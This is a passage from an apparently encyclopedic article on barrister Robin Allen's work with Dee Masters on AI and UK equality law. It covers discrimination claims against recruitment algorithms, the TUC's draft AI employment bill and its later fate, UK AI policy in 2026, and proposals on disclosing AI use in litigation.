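| Did it disadvantage her? | The applicant | Her rejection | The applicant |
| Was the tool justified? | The employer | Proof that the scores predict good work and that no less harmful method would do | The employer or its supplier |

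If she can obtain the pass rates, she has a promising claim. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017) the Supreme Court held that claimants need not explain why a test produces worse results for their group. She can therefore show a disadvantage without knowing how the tool works, although the employer can still try to prove that she failed for an unrelated reason.

The employer must then justify the tool. Choosing capable staff is a legitimate aim, but saving money on recruitment would not be enough by itself, as *O'Brien* showed for pensions. If the supplier refuses to explain how the software works, the employer may be unable to prove that the scores measure anything useful. Allen and Masters predicted that secrecy would harm the employer at this stage.

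Without the pass rates, the applicant knows only that the tool rejected her. The EU court held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected candidate has no right to information about the recruitment process, although a court may treat a refusal to provide any as one sign of discrimination. An Article 15 request would give her only her own data. Allen and Masters suggested that claimants could pool their data. But even if all 100 women did so, they would learn that 18% of women had passed but not the rate for men.

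A direct discrimination claim would be harder. She would have to show that the tool marked her down because she was a woman, and the employer could reply that the men were better qualified. She could answer that only if the employer or its supplier told her whether the tool used her sex or a proxy for it, and how it scored a man with a similar CV.

### Later cases and scholarship

Allen and Masters predicted that discrimination lawyers would see more of these disputes, but the higher courts have offered little guidance. They reported in *Judges, Lawyers, and Litigation* (2024) that a search for "artificial intelligence" in the two main series of employment law reports had found nothing as of 4 November 2024. They knew of some cases in employment tribunals, but apparently no appeal court had tested their use of *Danfoss*.

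The general case law gives them limited support. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) the Supreme Court confirmed that the claimant must prove the initial facts. A tribunal may draw common-sense conclusions when an employer fails to produce evidence, but it does not have to.

Cases about public bodies have involved other legal points. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether their facial recognition software might be biased by race or sex. The Equality and Human Rights Commission concludes from the ruling that a public authority cannot rely on a lack of evidence. This resembles Allen and Masters's argument about secrecy, but it depends on the public sector equality duty, which does not bind ordinary private employers. According to the UK Human Rights Blog, the Home Office also scrapped a tool for sorting visa applications after campaigners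 challenged it, partly under the Equality Act.

In *The Motherhood Plan* (2021), the software's formula was public. It based pandemic grants for self-employed people on their average profits over three years, which reduced payments to women who had taken maternity leave. The High Court found no discrimination because it attributed the disadvantage to the women's past earnings rather than the scheme. Hacker (2022) finds this unconvincing and cites Allen and Masters for comparison. The Court of Appeal later accepted that the scheme had put the women at a disadvantage but held that the government had justified it.

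Scholarship supports the pair more on indirect than on direct discrimination. According to *Why the algorithmic recruiter discriminates*, machine learning prevents claimants from making even an initial case of direct discrimination, so the burden of proof never shifts to the employer. In indirect claims, most of the difficulty comes after the burden has shifted, when the employer disputes what caused the disadvantage.

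Claimants can do better when they can observe a system's results from outside. In February 2025 the Dutch equality body found that Facebook's algorithm had discriminated against women by showing job adverts according to gender stereotypes (Kgomosotho, 2025, *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination*). Researchers don't need access to the code to measure who sees an advert. A rejected job applicant can seldom observe a system's results in this way, and the Council of Europe (2025) still lists lack of transparency and access to justice among the gaps in European law.

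### Did they start the debate?

In their 2024 paper, Allen and Masters wrote that in 2018 they "started the debate in the UK" on using equality legislation to challenge discriminatory technology, but this claim is too strong.

On 13 November 2017 a magazine for employment solicitors published *Do Androids dream of the Equality Act?*, an article by the law firm Gowling WLG. It discussed software that ranks video interviews by comparing candidates' words, voices and facial expressions with those of an employer's best staff. The article argued that such software is part of the hiring "arrangements" that the Equality Act covers. It warned that the software could disadvantage people with facial disfigurements or depression, and suggested a face-to-face interview as a reasonable adjustment. Allen and Masters published their first article that same month, and it is unclear which article came first.

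Others in Britain were already discussing related questions. In 2017 the academics Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to an explanation under data protection law would be much of a remedy. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee reported on algorithms on 15 May 2018, after hearing evidence that recruitment software could repeat an employer's past preference for men. The passages Allen and Masters quoted from the committee's work concern bias and transparency, not how to bring a discrimination claim. On 29 June, Artificial Lawyer reported that the Law Society was seeking evidence on algorithms in the justice system.

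Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell later observed in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* that much of the legal work on algorithmic bias was American and that comparatively little examined EU law. Allen and Masters were among the first British lawyers to address that gap. Their account was unusually broad, covering the main kinds of discrimination claim and the problem of getting evidence.

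## The AI Law Consultancy's work and his present role

### A role for equality bodies

A public body with legal powers and a budget is more likely than a rejected job applicant to find out how a screening tool treats different groups. Allen and Masters discussed that possibility in *Regulating for an Equal AI*, a report for Equinet, the network of European equality bodies. Equality bodies, such as the Equality and Human Rights Commission in Great Britain, are national institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. A 2000 EU directive required every member state to have one for race discrimination.

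The report appeared in June 2020 and proposed, in the words of its subtitle, "a new role for equality bodies". Helena Dalli, the European Commissioner for Equality, wrote the preface, according to *AI and Equality Law* (2021), a notice by Univ, Allen's old college at Oxford. The European Commission was then preparing the law that became the EU's AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act lets public authorities that enforce equality law, but not individual claimants, demand documents about high-risk systems and ask for tests if the documents do not settle whether someone has broken the law. Many organisations took part in the debate over the Act, so there is no good reason to credit this provision to Equinet's report.

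### The TUC opinion

In March 2021 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British trade unions, published three reports on software that manages people. One described workers' experience and another was a manifesto. The third, *Technology Managing People*, was a legal opinion by Allen and Masters. The TUC's *The AI Bill project* (2024) lists the four gaps they identified in the law. Workers could not see how systems reached decisions about them, and had too little protection against discriminatory algorithms, little power over their data and little say in which systems their employers introduced.

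The first two gaps follow from the pair's 2018 argument about evidence. The others concern workers as a group. A union, for example, cannot look for patterns in how software treats staff unless somebody gives it the figures.

In May 2023 Mick Whitley, a Labour MP, introduced a bill based on the TUC's manifesto, but it lapsed when the parliamentary session ended that October. By then the TUC had set up a taskforce to produce a full draft bill and had commissioned Allen and Masters to write it. Two other barristers, Grace Corby and Jon Cook, assisted them, according to Cloisters. An advisory committee met three times between September 2023 and February 2024 and commented on each version. Its members came from unions, universities, research institutes, the trade body TechUK and the professional body for personnel managers. The TUC said that the policy in the draft bill was its own and did not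 commit the committee's members.

The TUC launched the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill on 18 April 2024. It also published a YouGov poll of 1,451 working adults, in which 77% opposed using AI to make hiring decisions and 86% opposed its use in firing. The bill would still have let employers use AI for both, under conditions.

### What the bill would require

The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill* (2024) covers "high-risk" decisions, meaning those that could affect a person's legal rights or have a similarly significant effect. This test comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Bill drops the condition that software must decide alone. It also covers decisions that an AI system only supports, so an employer could not avoid the Bill by having a manager approve the result.

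Under the bill, recruitment, pay, working hours, discipline and dismissal count as high-risk unless the employer proves otherwise. The drafters give the example of a supermarket that sets shifts by analysing footfall and the weather. The bill would apply even though the system uses no data about the staff. It would not apply to a factory that uses AI to decide how many bottles to make, if this does not change anyone's shifts.

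| Provision | What the employer would have to do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the system before using it and at least every 12 months, including its logic, data, accuracy and risks to workers' rights | The first assessment may omit details that are not reasonably practicable to provide |
| Consultation | Share the assessment with staff and discuss their concerns at least a month before use, then every year; also consult a recognised union or other staff representatives | Neither staff nor unions get a veto |
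| Register | List the systems in use, their purpose and the kinds of data they process | Only so far as reasonably practicable |
| Explanation | Explain in writing, free and within 28 days, how a harmful decision affects the person | The person must normally ask within three months; no duty if an explanation is not reasonably practicable |
| Human reconsideration | Have a trained person with power to change the decision look at it again within 28 days | The person must normally ask within six months |

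The yearly assessments would have to cover what the system had actually done. In one of the drafters' examples, software flags warehouse workers who seem to be acting unsafely. After a year, a manager checks 10% of the alerts against CCTV, records how many were wrong and examines whether some groups had more false alerts than others. Such checks would produce the comparative figures that claimants now struggle to get.

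Another example shows the purpose of human reconsideration. An employee who has recovered after long absences through stress is off again, with a doctor's note. The absence software fails to process the note and puts her on a final written warning. She could take the decision to a person able to reverse it.

The section on reconsideration appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts an employer when giving an *explanation* is not reasonably practicable, the same wording as in the section on explanations. Read literally, the exemption would remove workers' right to human review when the software is hardest to understand, which is when they would need it most.

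The bill would also ban high-risk decisions that use emotion recognition to a worker's detriment, such as software that judges from facial expressions whether someone is committing fraud. A dismissal that unfairly relied on a high-risk decision would be automatically unfair from the first day of employment. Unions could ask for the data that an employer uses in AI decisions about their members, normally in anonymous form. Employees would have a right to ignore work messages outside their agreed hours, except in an emergency or under a collective or workforce agreement.

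### A new burden of proof and a new defence

The bill's boldest change is to replace the Equality Act's shifting burden of proof with one that lies on the employer from the start. A worker who alleged discrimination through an employer's reliance on AI would win unless the employer proved that neither the system nor the people using it had discriminated. A rejected applicant would no longer need the pass rates of men and women to start a case.

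Employers often buy tools they cannot explain, so many would fail to prove this. The bill therefore gives them a defence with three conditions. The employer must not have created or modified the system. It must have audited the system for discrimination, at every stage of its development, before using it for high-risk decisions. It must also have had safeguards in place afterwards, including monitored steps to stop staff using the system in a discriminatory way.

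The drafters test the defence with the example of a manager who dismisses a junior employee after weighing five factors, one of them an AI tool's output. The employer had audited the tool and told managers to record their reasons, but the defence fails because nobody checked that they did so properly. The manager is not personally liable, however, because the bill protects employees who relied on the employer's AI to any extent.

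The defence succeeds in another of their examples, in which a woman complains that software keeps assigning her to inferior projects because of her sex. Her employer cannot explain the assignments, but she loses because it audited the system before use and reviews its effects every year. The bill leaves open claims against others who helped build the system, but it creates no new claim against them for discrimination at work. Someone in her position could therefore suffer discrimination and have nobody to sue for it.

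### Objections and the bill's status

The then Conservative government did not accept that a new law was needed yet. In The Independent's *TUC calls for AI to be regulated in the workplace*, a spokesperson for the technology department replied that the UK was leading the world on responsible AI adoption, and that the government was supporting existing regulators with £10 million, which would help make any later legislation effective.

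Law firms that advise employers raised practical objections. CMS warned of a substantial administrative burden in *Is the UK's pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable*, and Reed Smith wrote in *AI in the workplace* that Parliament was unlikely to pass the bill as drafted.

The drafters had anticipated some of this. Their notes describe the approach as "not to be overly prescriptive" about technology. The bill would take effect two years after it passed, and approved trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, could suspend parts of it. Ministers could also relax the main duties for employers with fewer than ten staff, but a firm of 15 people would still need the same assessments, consultations and register as a bank. Allen and Masters answered the argument for waiting in Computer Weekly's *TUC publishes legislative proposal to protect workers from AI*, saying that legal rules were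 urgently necessary. They added that many people had called for control of AI at work, but "none had previously done the heavy lifting necessary to draft the legislation".

Labour looked more receptive. The Morning Star reported that Justin Madders, its employment spokesman, was due to speak at the launch. He became employment minister when Labour won the election that July, but the new government left the TUC's proposals out of its Employment Rights Bill.

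On 21 July 2025 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Employment Rights Bill in the House of Lords. It would have required "workplace AI risk and impact assessments", similar to the risk assessments in the TUC's bill, and a fresh assessment after any substantial change to a system (Parallel Parliament, *Employment Rights Bill*, 2025). He cited the TUC's bill in his speech (Westminster Brief, *Employment Rights Bill*). Ministers offered a consultation instead. Lenihan and Webb (2025), in *Employment Law Review*, reported that it would include proposals for employers to consult staff when adopting new technology.

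Progress since then has been narrow, and in late 2026 the TUC's bill remained a proposal. The Employment Rights Act became law in December 2025. In 2026 the TUC was still asking the government to legislate for the bill's provisions in *Artificial intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its evidence to a parliamentary committee. By August ministers were consulting on workplace monitoring, and TechRadar's *UK government could force bosses to consult employees* reported that employers might have to consult staff before introducing surveillance tools.

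### UK policy in 2026

Britain still has no general AI statute. At least 13 regulators have some responsibility for AI, but none works only on it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The government had promised a bill on the most advanced models. But according to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the consultation was running late and that they expected the bill to be too narrow to deal even with systems such as ChatGPT.

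The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report describes the existing law as "patchy and confused" and calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants the government to ban the most dangerous uses of AI and regulate others according to risk. The harms it heard about included software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

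It also objected that technology companies can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to spot the risks. The TUC's bill only partly addresses this, because its audit defence protects a careful employer without making the developer liable to the worker. The two sets of proposals overlap on transparency and discrimination, but that is not evidence that Allen influenced the committee. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and it received more than 70 written submissions.

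The committee hoped a change of government would help. A new prime minister had taken office as the inquiry ended, and in July Kanishka Narayan became Minister for Artificial Intelligence with the right to attend Cabinet. The government had two months to respond to the report.

### Judges, lawyers and AI

In November 2024 Allen and Masters wrote a paper about AI in their own profession for the Employment Law Bar Association, which Allen had once chaired. They pointed out that no British legislation, regulation or case law specifically controlled how judges, lawyers and litigants used AI, although lawyers were already trying it out. They also knew from industry contacts that businesses hoped to sell tools that could predict an opponent's written argument or draft versions of the judgment.

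Allen and Masters examined a remark by Lord Justice Birss, a Court of Appeal judge, who had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the result in a judgment. He called ChatGPT "jolly useful" and took full responsibility for the text. Allen and Masters accepted that he could check the paragraph because he already knew the answer, but a judge who used software to summarise unread papers could not check the summary. They wanted common standards that did not depend on each judge's caution.

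Disclosure was central to their proposals. Judges, lawyers and parties should have to reveal when and how they had used AI, in enough detail for others to judge whether the process was fair. This might mean keeping every input and output. The parties would need a way to challenge the use of AI, and should be able to learn about a tool's training data and the results of any audit. The pair cited a precedent from the business courts, where witness statements must be in the witness's own words and lawyers must be open about how they prepared them. A tribunal might doubt a witness if it learnt that AI had written the statement.

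They conceded that these duties were onerous but considered them a necessary condition of using AI in litigation. If barristers had to log every query, many would find it simpler not to use the tools, or to use them without admitting it.

The pair compared training on AI with training for the Human Rights Act, which Allen had helped to prepare for. Before that Act came into force, every judge took an intensive course on the Strasbourg court's case law. The pair cited J. Croft (2000), who found that the time needed for this training was the main factor in setting the starting date of October 2000. They knew of no specific AI training for judges in the UK.

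They warned against drawing trite conclusions from the comparison but thought it "not entirely inapt". It is more useful for showing how much effort is needed than as a model to follow, because the government could delay the Human Rights Act until judges were ready, whereas lawyers already have AI software on their computers. A course on AI would also date faster than one on case law.

"We are in no sense technophobes," they wrote, and they thought AI might make some decisions more accurately and with less discrimination than people do. They also discussed *Surridge*, a 2024 case about a freedom of information request. A keyword search had found over 3,500 emails, and the Cabinet Office refused the request because it would take about 29 hours to answer. The applicant argued unsuccessfully that the Cabinet Office should have used AI, but Allen and Masters predicted that courts might one day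 criticise parties for *not* using it, for instance by cutting a winner's costs when software could have done the work cheaply.

Allen spoke to discrimination lawyers about the subject in February 2025. *Fair Use of AI in Litigation* (Allen and Masters, 2025) listed questions that lawyers should ask their judge and opponent, and questions they might have to answer themselves. One of the risks it identified was an imbalance of power between a party with good AI tools and one without.

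The courts have since concentrated on accuracy. In June 2025 the Divisional Court in *Ayinde v Haringey* considered two cases of actual or suspected AI use in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. It warned that lawyers who failed to check such citations could be referred to their regulator or face contempt proceedings, and that guidance alone was not enough. The Bar Council updated its guidance that November. Allen and Masters had called the earlier version useful but too limited, because it covered only large language models and did not bind barristers.

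The judges have not gone as far on disclosure of AI use as Allen and Masters wanted. The judiciary revised its AI guidance twice in 2025 but kept the view that lawyers who use AI responsibly need not normally mention it. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, set up a working group that year to consider whether rules should govern the use of AI in preparing court documents. Employment tribunals have separate rules, and Allen and Masters had thought the tribunals would need their own rules on AI.

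### Other commissions

Most of this record of the consultancy's other work is the pair's own account, from the paper's appendix. In 2020 and 2021 they devised and taught a Council of Europe course on AI and discrimination for British regulators, which they understood had since reached France and Spain. In 2021 they wrote an opinion for the Legal Education Foundation, a charity, on how the government's data reform plans would affect discrimination claims. Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The UN's special rapporteur on disability rights commissioned them for a report on AI and presented it in March 2022. They also contributed to a House of Lords report on technology in the justice system, according to Cloisters' *Robin Allen QC and Dee Masters contribute to new report*. Later they advised the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches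 the effects of AI on society, on how far existing rules cover newer kinds of AI in the public sphere. In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office selected them to help draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. About a thousand people and organisations took part, so their selection shows recognition more than influence.

### His present role

Allen still practises at Cloisters, where his fields include employment, equality, human rights, public law and AI. Much of this work takes place outside court. He works as an arbitrator and mediator, and has decided a dispute under Mauritian law between a chief executive and a company. He is also on the panel of barristers whom the Equality and Human Rights Commission can instruct, and is a trustee of the London Emergencies Trust and the Equal Rights Trust. His recent public work includes representing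 councils in the COVID-19 inquiry. He and Masters still run the AI Law Consultancy and its website.

He is also honorary president of the Discrimination Law Association, which brings together lawyers, advisers and campaigners. He succeeded Sir Geoffrey Bindman, a solicitor and campaigner for equality who died in November 2025. When it announced the appointment, the association recalled that Allen had acted for Surinder Singh, whom it described as the first serving police officer to sue his force successfully for racial discrimination. Allen called Bindman's work an inspiration and said he wanted in particular to encourage the next generation of equality lawyers and activists to join.
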